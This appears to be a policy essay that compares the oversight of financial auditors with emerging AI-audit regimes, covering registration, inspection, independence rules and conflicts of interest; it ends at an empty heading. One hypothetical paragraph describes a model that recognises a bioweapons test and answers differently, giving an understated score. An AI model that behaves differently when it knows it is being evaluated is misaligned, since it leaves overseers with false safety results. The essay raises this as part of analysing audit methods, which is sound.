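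A regulator can be slow to act even after it has seen warning signs. PCAOB inspectors had found serious faults in the audits of BF Borgers, a Colorado firm, but the firm went on signing opinions for hundreds of companies. In May 2024 the SEC charged it with a "massive fraud" affecting more than 1,500 filings. The firm's staff had copied working papers from earlier years, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never took place. BF Borgers and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and accepted permanent bans from SEC work, and the firm's clients had to find new auditors at once.

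In June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist, after EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. Germany had a public regulator for auditors, but it punished EY only in 2023, with a fine of €500,000 and a two-year ban on taking new clients of public importance. By then the regulator's head had lost his job for trading Wirecard shares while his office was looking into EY. Inspection can raise the general standard of audits without preventing the worst failures, because inspectors read only a few files a year at each firm and will usually miss the ones with serious problems.

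Governments tend to lose interest in inspection between scandals. In 2025 House Republicans tried to abolish the PCAOB and give its duties to the SEC, but the provision broke the Senate's budget rules. The PCAOB's chair then resigned at the SEC chairman's request, and the SEC appointed a largely new board and cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by about 9%. In Britain, a review after Carillion's collapse recommended replacing the FRC with a regulator that had stronger legal powers. Successive governments promised a bill, but ministers dropped it in January 2026.

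### How four firms came to dominate

Eight firms dominated the auditing of large companies in the 1980s. Mergers reduced them to five by 1998, and Andersen's collapse left Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. In 2008 the US Government Accountability Office reported that these four audited 98% of American public companies with more than $1 billion in revenue.

Licensing is only one barrier to auditing large companies. Any properly licensed firm can register with the PCAOB, but a multinational company needs an auditor with staff in dozens of countries, specialists in its industry and enough money to survive a lawsuit. Inspection adds costs that a large firm can spread over many clients. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the public-company market after Sarbanes-Oxley. On average, they had been worse than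 those that stayed, and the auditors that replaced them were more likely to warn that a client might not survive. Higher entry costs thus reduced competition but also removed some bad auditors.

Regulators find it hard to punish an audit firm severely when only four large ones are left. In 2005 federal prosecutors settled with KPMG over illegal tax shelters for $456 million. An indictment might have destroyed the firm, as it had Andersen, and left large companies with three auditors to choose from. AI auditing may have this problem sooner, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and not many more organisations able to test their models. If a regulator suspended one of three qualified AI auditors, some developers could be unable to meet a legal duty to have an audit.

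### California's register

From 1 January 2029, nobody in California may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term covers audits of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that only measures what a model can do may therefore not have to register.

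New York in 1896 tested candidates but let others do the work too. California allows only registered auditors to do the work, and it registers them without a test. An applicant supplies its contact details, any certifications it holds, a list of the California laws it audits under and a description of itself of up to 500 words. It must also file its standard operating procedure, including the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate, though it may redact trade secrets. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. A registered auditor must use staff who are competent for the job and follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist, but the Act does not require the agency to check this before registering the auditor.

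Enforcement begins with a complaint. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency may then investigate. It can refer the case to the attorney general, or remove the auditor from the register after giving it notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. Auditors must keep the documents behind their results for ten years, but the Act doesn't provide for routine inspections. A developer is unlikely to complain about a report that is better than it deserves. The best hope for a complaint is an employee of the auditor, whom the Act protects from retaliation. New York City's reliance on complaints to enforce its hiring-tool audits is not an encouraging precedent.

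Licensed accountants must also register, but if they follow their profession's rules, the law treats them as meeting its requirements on independence, competence and the contents of reports. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the Act, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. This spares accountants from having to follow two sets of rules, and their profession's rules do require competence. However, those rules were written for other kinds of work, and an accountancy board may struggle to tell whether an accountant tested a model properly.

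A companion law creates a higher tier. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the same agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations. Applicants will have to demonstrate their qualifications, submit their proposed benchmarks and methods, and provide documents that let the agency verify their claims. These requirements are much closer to the 1896 examination. The working groups that help write the criteria must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology best, but their employers would benefit from an easy test.

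The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation if an organization departs from proper standards, makes false statements in applications or audit reports, has conflicts of interest, keeps poor records or has lapses in cybersecurity. To monitor designated organizations, the law relies on the annual report each writes on its own methods and any changes in its funding or governance. An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, which could have grown into something like the PCAOB.

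No developer has to hire one of these organizations, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits. OpenAI also welcomed the laws, though it would rather have the federal government require technical assessments. The timing makes California's work hard to borrow, because Illinois developers must start hiring auditors on the day California's criteria are due, and the California register opens a year later.

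Virginia is still deciding whether to have a system. An act in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) requires the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate the feasibility and impact of a framework for verification organizations. The commission must consider existing standards, ways of judging safeguards, other states' practices and the cost. Its report was due by 1 November 2026, according to Williams Mullen's *General Assembly Hot Topic Bills* (2026).

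Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* presents the act as a step towards licensing and predicts that legislators will consider a bill in early 2027, though the act's wording does not commit them to one. The budget does not suggest great ambition either. An amendment described in the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) provides $25,000 for the study, less than a tenth of Brundage and colleagues' lowest cost estimate for a single audit at their shallowest level.

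### Two systems that supervise the auditor

The European Union already has a system for approving product assessors and monitoring them afterwards. A notified body is an organisation, usually private, that a national authority has approved to check products against EU law before they go on sale. Under the AI Act, it must show that it is competent, independent of the companies it assesses and insured. The national authority continues to monitor it and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its approval. The European Commission can investigate if it doubts that a body is competent.

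Notified bodies will assess few AI systems, though. The AI Act lets companies assess most high-risk systems themselves, including those that screen job applicants or judge creditworthiness. Notified bodies mainly handle certain biometric systems and AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices. The Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models, so the hypothetical developer would not need a notified body for its model.

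The other system is based on international standards. ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage its use and development of AI, and private certifiers issue certificates to companies that meet it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers. National accreditation bodies, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, use it to decide which certifiers to accredit, and recheck them periodically.

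Their assessors read a certifier's files and also accompany its auditors to a client to watch them work, which inspectors like the PCAOB's do not normally do. The auditors cannot invent a meeting that an assessor attended, although they can behave better while being watched. Accreditation also costs the certifier money and is usually optional, so a company can buy a certificate from a body that nobody has accredited. The larger limitation is that the certificate covers how a company is managed, and a well-managed company can still build a dangerous model.

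### Three proposals in Congress and one from Anthropic

Federal legislators disagree about whether private auditors should evaluate AI systems at all. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, which would set up a system for evaluating advanced models and could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

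The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would use independent verification organizations. MONITOR would also require federal approval before a company could release an advanced model, but FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that the original FRONTIER bill would have had auditors judge whether the largest developers' precautions were good enough. That requires more of an auditor than checking a company against its own promises, so the choice of auditor matters more. The new regulator would be the natural body to inspect the verification organizations.

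The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. In 1933, Congress passed over the similar option of having the government do financial audits itself. Government evaluators have no client to lose, and the public does not need a separate inspectorate to check whether commercial auditors have become too lenient. But the government can also come under pressure to approve a national champion's model, and Irwin reports that many people who work on these proposals think the government is too slow and too exposed to politics for the job. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

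A few weeks earlier, one of its sponsors, Representative Sara Jacobs, had told Irwin about a compromise in which the bill would include verification organizations and the government would do some of their work until enough of them existed. This order seems sensible, because government evaluators could develop methods and train people, and would then know enough to inspect the private organizations that succeeded them.

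Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would instead let evaluators work without a licence. This can be defended while methods are changing quickly, because a licence based on today's tests might exclude the people who invent better ones. Small research groups would also struggle with the paperwork. But if anyone can be an evaluator, the only entry test is being chosen by a developer, and a developer that wants a lenient evaluator can look until it finds one. Open entry would be much safer if somebody inspected the evaluations afterwards.

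### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the nearest deadline of the arrangements and specifies the least about auditors. Six AI companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino reports that it is two pages long and describes four layers of control. A company should have internal controls over its models' capabilities and behaviour, and an internal team to check that they work. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive the findings and see that managers fix the problems. This closely resembles an audit of internal controls at a public company.

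The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable, which Stan sets out:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and publish a dated plan for its technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the safeguards and try to convene independent directors to check that it is complying |

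Companies had 28 days from publication to find an auditor, and must hire one a month before they need to have standards for the auditor to apply. The auditor could use that month to plan, but it might also help write the standards and would then be judging its own advice.

The accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter entry rules would probably bring it business, but the criticism is sound. As in Illinois, a cursory audit would satisfy the terms.

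Nobody is due to inspect the result, either. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, according to Mascellino. Colonel Carter gave a similar answer in 1933. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the deadlines. He knows the precedent because he used to chair the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB.

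Only the European and ISO systems clearly provide for regular checks on the examiner:

| Scheme | Who may do the work | Who checks the examiner |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who registers | State agency, after a complaint; accountancy board for accountants |
| California SB 813 | Organizations the state designates | State agency can suspend them; no routine inspection |
| EU AI Act | Bodies a national authority approves | National authority, continuously |
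| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers an accreditation body approves | Accreditation body, by reading files and watching audits |
| FRONTIER and MONITOR bills | Independent verification organizations | New Commerce Department regulator would run the system |
| SAFE AI draft | Government evaluators | The government itself |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators without a licence | No licensing authority |
| White House accord | Anyone the company hires | Nobody |

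### Accountants, engineers or both

Any rule for admitting AI auditors has to specify what they should know. Accountants have an advantage because they already belong to a profession with examinations, a code of ethics and regulators who can bar them from practice. They are trained to ask whether a record is complete, whether somebody altered it and whether a manager's explanation fits the documents. Much of an Illinois audit will consist of such questions.

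An accountant may not see what is wrong with a genuine record, though. Suppose the hypothetical developer's framework requires a bioweapons test before each release. The file contains a test of the right model, with the right date and a score of 12%, below the threshold of 20%. A technical evaluator might notice that the developer ran the test without the web search that users have, or that the model had recognised the test and answered differently. With web search, the model might have scored 27%, which is above the threshold, but the accountant would have found full compliance.

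Technical evaluators can find such things, and METR and a few similar organisations already test models at developers' invitation. But knowing how to test a model does not teach an evaluator how to discover that the developer supplied the wrong one or left an embarrassing result out of the file. Many evaluators also come from research, where the people who provide data usually want them to reach the truth, while an auditor has to allow for the possibility that the client doesn't want the truth found.

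Teams that combine technical and assurance skills are the obvious answer, and finance already uses mixed teams. Desai argues that both kinds of skill are necessary and that neither automatically qualifies a person to assess every part of an AI system. The AICPA, the accountants' institute, has joined the certification company AIUC in a product that combines SOC 2, an accountant's examination of a company's controls over security and related matters, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

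When accountants and engineers audit together, each group may assume the other has dealt with a problem. One person should therefore sign for the whole audit and know enough to challenge both groups, as the lead auditor does in finance. An accountant with good technical staff could lead an audit of safety practices, but an engineer should lead one that consists mostly of testing models. Entry rules that license only one profession would exclude suitable lead auditors for one of these kinds of audit.

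### Too few people to hire

There may be too few qualified people to meet whatever rules are set. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of the relevant skills, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one" and that few people can answer the technical questions and the related ones about companies' internal governance. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that designs audit standards, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask" but did not think the problem was insurmountable.

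Demand for auditors could grow quickly. A Massachusetts bill, whose final text legislators were still negotiating in November 2026, would require an annual compliance audit and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. Each developer would need about four pieces of work a year, so the six companies in the White House accord would need 24 if the law applied to all of them. If each piece took ten specialists two months, the work would occupy 40 people full time. That is small for a profession, but the work requires rare skills, and AI companies want to hire the same people. Testing every material change would take far more people.

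Strict entry rules would make the shortage worse at first. New York dealt with this problem in 1896 by excusing established practitioners from the examination, which gave the new profession members immediately but lowered their quality somewhat. An AI law could do the same with provisional licences that expire after a few years. It would then need to provide for inspectors from the start, because inspection would be the main way to discover which provisional auditors were competent.

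Inspectors of AI auditors would have to come from the same small group of people as the auditors themselves. The PCAOB recruits heavily from the firms it inspects, and the KPMG affair began when some PCAOB employees left to join KPMG. An AI inspectorate would have even fewer places to recruit from, and most candidates would have worked for an AI auditor or developer, or would hope to work for one next.

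## Testing the auditor for conflicts of interest

An inspector who hopes to work for an audit firm has a reason to be lenient, as does an auditor who hopes to work for a client. Independence rules are meant to identify such reasons before an audit begins and exclude auditors whose reasons are too strong. The IESBA code sorts these reasons into five threats and distinguishes independence of mind from independence in appearance.

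| Threat | How it could affect the hypothetical auditor | Main rules against it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | It owns shares in the developer, or fears losing the $6 million fee | Bans on shareholdings and on fees that depend on the result; limits on fees from one client |
| Self-review | It helped write the safety framework it now has to judge | Bans on selling certain services to audit clients |
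| Advocacy | It lobbies legislators on the developer's behalf | Bans on promoting the client's shares or representing it in disputes |
| Familiarity | Its lead auditor has worked with the same safety staff for ten years, or is married to one of them | Rotation of partners or firms; limits on family ties; waiting periods before auditors and clients hire each other's staff |
| Intimidation | The developer threatens to replace it over a bad finding | Bans on coercing auditors; public notice when a company dismisses one |

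Auditors must look for these threats, judge how serious each one is, and remove it, reduce it or turn down the work. They might reduce a familiarity threat, for example, by having a partner from another office review the file. This flexibility helps with unusual cases, but it leaves auditors judging their own conflicts, so the code also bans some arrangements outright.

The SEC starts from four principles: an auditor should not share interests with a client or have interests that conflict with the client's, audit its own work, act as the client's manager or employee, or act as the client's advocate. An AI auditor could easily break the rule against acting as a manager. If the developer let its auditor decide whether each model was safe to release, the auditor would be helping to run the company and would later have to judge its own decisions. The auditor can still report that a model fails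 the agreed criteria, provided someone else decides what to do about it.

### From shareholdings to consulting

American rules began with shareholdings. In 1933 the Federal Trade Commission, which administered the Securities Act before the SEC existed, disqualified accountants who had any interest in a client. In 1936 the SEC relaxed this to any "substantial" interest, and a year later it rejected a firm because one partner's shares in the client made up more than 1% of that partner's wealth. The SEC dropped the word "substantial" in 1950, so it no longer had to compare a shareholding with the accountant's wealth.

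Large firms can struggle to follow even a simple rule. In January 2000 an investigator appointed under a settlement with the SEC reported that PricewaterhouseCoopers staff had admitted to about 8,000 breaches, mostly of the rules on investments. Nearly half of the firm's American partners had reported at least one. Many breaches were trivial, such as a partner holding shares in a client that a distant office audited. The SEC responded by limiting most of the investment ban to people who work on an audit or can influence it, and their immediate families.

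By then consulting worried the SEC more. The largest audit firms earned more from consulting and tax work than from audits, often from the same clients. Arthur Levitt, the SEC chairman who had attacked the misuse of materiality, proposed banning most consulting for audit clients. Andersen, Deloitte and KPMG fought the proposal, and the SEC adopted a compromise in November 2000. The new rule restricted several services but still let auditors design a client's financial computer systems under certain conditions and do up to 40% of a large client's internal audit work. It also required companies to publish what they paid their auditors, which turned out to be its most useful part.

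### Enron and Andersen

Enron disclosed that in 2000 it paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal audit in the 1990s, so it was partly checking its own work. Several of Enron's senior finance staff, including the chief accounting officer, had come from Andersen.

In February 2001 Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. An internal email recorded that they were uneasy about Enron's accounting and that its fees might reach $100 million a year. They kept the client. Soon afterwards Enron complained about an Andersen specialist who had objected to some of its accounting, and Andersen removed the specialist from the account. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme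 Court overturned the conviction in 2005, when almost nothing remained of the firm.

Enron's $52 million in fees was about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could easily have survived losing Enron. But the Houston office and the career of the partner in charge of the audit depended on Enron far more. The consulting fees probably made the conflict of interest worse, though the $25 million audit fee alone would have been worth protecting.

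### The American and European reforms

Congress treated consulting as a cause of the scandal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling their audit clients certain services, including bookkeeping, financial computer systems, valuations, internal audit and management functions. Other services, including most tax work, need the audit committee's approval. The European Union went further after the financial crisis with a 2014 reform that took effect in 2016 and covers listed companies, banks and insurers.

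| Subject | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Other services | Ban on listed services | Longer list of banned services; fees for permitted ones capped at 70% of the average audit fee over three years |
| Lead partner | Must leave the audit after five years and stay away for five | Must leave after seven years and stay away for three |
| Audit firm | No limit | Ten years; countries may allow up to 20 if the company invites bids, or 24 with joint auditors |
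| Auditors who join a client | One year's wait before a member of the audit team takes a senior finance job | Two years' wait before a leading audit partner takes a senior job |
| Dependence on one client | No fixed percentage | Extra checks if a client provides more than 15% of the firm's fees for three years running |

The United States considered making companies change audit firms too. The Government Accountability Office studied the idea in 2003 and advised waiting to see how the other reforms worked. The PCAOB revived it in 2011. In 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 for a bill to forbid it, and the PCAOB dropped the idea.

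Firms still break the bans on services. In 2019 PwC agreed to pay the SEC more than $7.9 million, partly because it had helped design and install financial reporting software for an audit client. PwC staff had described the work so that it looked permissible. An AI auditor could do the same by calling its advice on a safety framework a "readiness review".

### Whether other fees make auditors lenient

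Once companies had to publish their auditors' fees, researchers could test what Congress assumed. In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002), Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson examined the first disclosures of 3,074 companies. Companies that spent a larger share of their auditor fees on non-audit services more often just met or beat analysts' forecasts, and had larger discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates. Both can indicate that managers are adjusting profits to hit targets. Share prices dipped slightly when companies disclosed high non-audit fees.

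A fast-growing company may buy a lot of consulting and also have large accruals for ordinary business reasons. *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew, 2003) adjusted the accruals of 3,170 companies for performance and found no sign that heavy buyers of consulting inflated their profits. *Fees Paid to Audit Firms, Accrual Choices, and Corporate Governance* (David Larcker and Scott Richardson, 2004) found a link between consulting purchases and large accruals in only about 8.5% of its sample, mostly companies with weak governance.

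Accruals are an indirect measure, so other researchers looked at what auditors reported. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam studied 1,158 companies in financial distress. Auditors who earned high consulting fees from a client were no less likely to warn that it might fail.

William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz (2004) used better fee data in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, with payments separated by type of service. They compared companies that restated their accounts for 1995 to 2000 with similar companies that did not. They found no significant link between restatements and fees for computer systems or internal audit, two of the services that Congress had banned. Companies that bought tax services from their auditors restated less often, perhaps because auditors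 learned about the business from the tax work. Only fees for miscellaneous other services had some association with more restatements.

These studies offer little support for Congress's list of banned services. However, companies restate only the errors that somebody finds, and a very lenient auditor might make errors less likely to be found. The studies also provide little evidence about independence in appearance. The case for a ban is therefore strongest when the auditor would be checking its own advice, because readers have good reason to distrust that arrangement even if the average effect on the accounts is small.

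### Bias that auditors may not notice

Experiments can vary an auditor's loyalties while keeping the evidence the same. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman had participants value a company on behalf of a buyer or a seller. Their valuations favoured the side they represented. The bias remained when the researchers then asked for private valuations and rewarded accuracy, so the participants seem to have believed their own biased estimates.

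Professional auditors behaved similarly. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes a study in which 139 of them each read five ambiguous accounting cases, imagining that either the company or an outside investor had hired them. Those who imagined working for the company were on average 30% more likely to accept its accounting. The effect could be larger in a real audit, where auditors have a client to lose, or smaller, because colleagues check their work and they may fear a lawsuit.

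Telling auditors to be honest will not achieve much if they do not notice their own bias, and disclosing a conflict may make matters worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked advisers who could inspect a jar of coins to help other people estimate its value. Advisers paid for accurate estimates suggested $16.48 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested $20.16 when they kept the conflict secret and $24.16 when they disclosed it. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the bias. Auditors who have disclosed a conflict may also feel freer to favour the client, although they face professional penalties that the advisers did not.

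### Whether changing auditors helps

A new auditor has fewer friends at the client but also knows less about it. James Myers, Linda Myers and Thomas Omer studied 42,302 company-years in *Exploring the Term of the Auditor-Client Relationship and the Quality of Earnings* (2003) and found less extreme accruals where auditors had served longer. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy found in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (2004) that fraud was more likely in an auditor's first three years. But these companies had chosen when to change auditors, and companies in trouble are more likely to switch, which could make new auditors look worse than they are.

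Italy provides better evidence because it has long required listed companies to change audit firms every nine years. Mara Cameran, Jere Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that incoming auditors charged 16% less than their predecessors while working about 17% more hours than normal. The quality of reported earnings was lower in the new auditors' first three years, and they later raised their fees. Using data from an earlier period in Italy, Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta (2016) found in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* that auditors were stricter in the last three years before a forced change. Both findings could be true if auditors know little about a new client at first and become more careful when a successor will soon read their files.

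Spain briefly required companies to rotate audit firms, then dropped the rule. In *Does Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation Enhance Auditor Independence?* (2009), Emiliano Ruiz-Barbadillo and colleagues studied 1,326 company-years and found no evidence that the rule had made auditors more willing to warn that a client might fail.

Replacing the audit partner but keeping the firm loses less knowledge than replacing the firm. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang, 2014) uses Chinese records of the corrections auditors made to companies' draft accounts. Auditors made more corrections in a departing partner's last year and in a new partner's first year.

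Partner rotation therefore looks like the better starting point for AI. The hypothetical developer would make 240 material changes to its model during the ten years that the EU lets an audit firm keep a client, so a five-year limit for the lead auditor would be generous. Forcing the developer to change firms would be risky while only a few firms can do the work, and some of them may already be advising the developer.

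### Why two fee tests disagree

Fee limits are meant to measure how much losing a client would hurt an auditor. Under the IESBA code, a firm that receives more than 15% of its total fees from one listed client for two years running must disclose this and consider having an outside accountant review the second year's audit before it signs. After five years it must normally resign. The hypothetical auditor's $6 million fee is 12% of its $50 million revenue, which is below that threshold but above the 10% limit that British rules set for listed clients.

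Now suppose that $3 million of the auditor's existing revenue comes from advisory work for the same developer. Its total revenue is still $50 million, but its dependence rises:

- **Dependence on the client:** ($6 million + $3 million) ÷ $50 million = 18%, above the code's 15% threshold.
- **Advisory work compared with the audit:** $3 million ÷ $6 million = 50%, below the EU's 70% cap, assuming that the audit fee has been steady for three years.

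The tests disagree because they use different denominators. The code compares everything the client pays with the auditor's total income, which shows how much the auditor would lose if the client left. The EU cap compares advisory fees with the audit fee, to stop a firm from treating the audit as a way to win consulting work, and it ignores the size of the firm. Andersen's position with Enron was the reverse of the hypothetical auditor's. Enron provided only 0.6% of Andersen's revenue, but other fees were 108% of the audit fee. The EU also has its own 15% test, so the hypothetical auditor would face extra checks there too after three years.

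Either test can reward odd behaviour. For example, the auditor could pass the dependence test by cutting its audit fee to $4 million and keeping the advisory work. Its revenue would fall to $48 million and its dependence to 14.6%, just below the threshold. Advisory fees would then be 75% of the audit fee, above the cap once the three-year average had caught up. Neither test accounts for the subject of the advice, though being paid $100,000 to write the developer's bioweapons thresholds could do more damage than being paid $3 million to train its sales staff.

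A 15% limit would also be difficult to meet in such a small market. An auditor that earned all its revenue in equal parts from the six companies in the White House accord would receive 16.7% from each. It would need at least seven equal clients, or enough other work to bring each client's share under the limit. These limits apply to financial audits, so legislators would have to adapt them. They could allow new AI auditors a higher percentage for a few years and require an outside review of their work in the meantime.

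### The conflict rules for AI auditors

No AI scheme has copied the whole set of rules from finance. The main ones choose different parts of it:

| Scheme | Money | People |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | No interest likely to impair the auditor's independence; a reasonable audit fee is allowed | No job talks during the audit; one-year wait for some former employees |
| Illinois SB 315 | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; no payment that depends on results | Auditor must report staff conflicts and how it manages them |
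| AEF-1 | Developer may not control the evaluator; evaluator must disclose certain shareholdings | Evaluator must state whether its staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Compulsory disclosure of financial ties; search for other ways to pay | Waiting periods in both directions |

AB 1405, California's law on registering AI auditors, has the clearest rule on self-review. Under the text in CalMatters, an auditor may not evaluate a system, process or control that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client. It also may not assign anyone to an audit who worked for the client in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility for what is being audited. The law doesn't limit fees or require rotation, although the state agency may adopt further standards.

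The law was stricter in draft. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis (2025), the April 2025 version barred auditors from having any financial interest apart from the audit fee, and made them wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the developer. The enacted law bans seeking or accepting such a job only while a person is taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore apply to the developer as soon as the audit ends, and might want the report to please the developer for that reason.

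Illinois has stricter rules on financial ties. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and may not make payment depend on the findings. But accountants use "financial interest" to mean shares, loans and similar holdings. On that reading, the $3 million advisory contract would not disqualify the auditor in Illinois, though it would in California if the contract covered the controls under audit.

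Evaluators have also written their own standard, AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* dates to December 2025. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, founded and chairs. The forum's later open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), is stricter in some respects. It says evaluators working inside AI companies should not be owned or governed by frontier companies, have other significant commercial business with them, or accept any reward that depends on their findings. These conditions would rule out the advisory contract, whatever it covered.

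*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes the sharpest criticism of AEF-1, which is that the standard's question about employment covers only jobs that staff hold during the evaluation. It leaves out recent jobs, finished consulting contracts and pending job offers. Scientific journals commonly look further back. *PNAS*, for example, requires authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months.

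Bak-Coleman gives an example from METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR's published disclosures did mention the talks. AB 1405 would have required an auditor it covered to end the talks or take that person off the audit. That is a better rule than disclosure alone, because readers can do little with knowing that an evaluator might soon work for the company.

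AEF-1 also permits a competitor to control the evaluator, though the evaluator must disclose any shares the competitor owns. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, in April 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire. But an investor might benefit from a harsh report on a rival, and a rule like the Illinois one, which covers only ties to the audited company, would not cover that conflict. American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines count ties to a competing manufacturer as relevant, and panel members with such ties may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

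Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. They also propose standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor. The waiting periods would address more of the problem than AEF-1's question about current jobs, but someone still has to decide how long they should last and who should enforce them.

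### Donors, free computing and a small profession

Many AI evaluators are charities, so their most important financial relationship may be with a donor. Financial audit has few rules for this because donations do not fund audit firms. The closest precedent is an SEC rule on loans to auditors. For many years, the rule disqualified an auditor that had borrowed from anyone who owned more than 10% of the client's shares. In 2019 the SEC replaced the percentage with a test of whether the lender had significant influence over the client.

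That rule would catch few donors. A foundation might hold most of its wealth in shares of a large AI company but own only 1% of the company and have no influence over it. A better test would measure how much the evaluator's budget depends on the developer's share price. Suppose a donor provides 40% of an evaluator's budget and keeps 60% of its assets in the developer's shares. If the shares became worthless and the donor cut all its grants in proportion, the evaluator would lose 0.40 × 0.60 = 24% of its budget. This exaggerates the pressure, since a single unfavourable report is unlikely to make the shares worthless, but it allows a rough comparison with the 15% limit on fees.

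Free computing credits are easier to deal with. An evaluator needs access to a model to test it, just as an accountant needs access to the books. But if the evaluator also uses free credits for its own research, the developer is paying part of its running costs. Suppose the hypothetical developer gives its auditor $2 million of credits for other projects. Counting them as income raises the developer's share of the auditor's income from 12% to 15.4% (($6 million + $2 million) ÷ ($50 million + $2 million)). An evaluator could avoid this by paying the normal price for anything it does not need for the audit.

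The small number of experts causes a third difficulty. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces staff moving between AI companies, charities that fund AI safety, and evaluators. One METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce, and the head of another evaluator, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. The same organisations also keep appearing as evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. METR was already working inside Anthropic.

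Some movement between developers and evaluators is useful, because people who have worked at a developer know where it might hide a problem. Waiting periods would also be less restrictive than they first appear. Someone who left OpenAI last month can still audit the other five companies in the accord, so their new employer loses them for only one client. Delaying moves from evaluators to developers is harder on individuals, since a well-paid job at a developer is the obvious next step for many evaluators. It is also more necessary, because an evaluator who wants the job has a reason to impress the company.

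### The dispute over METR

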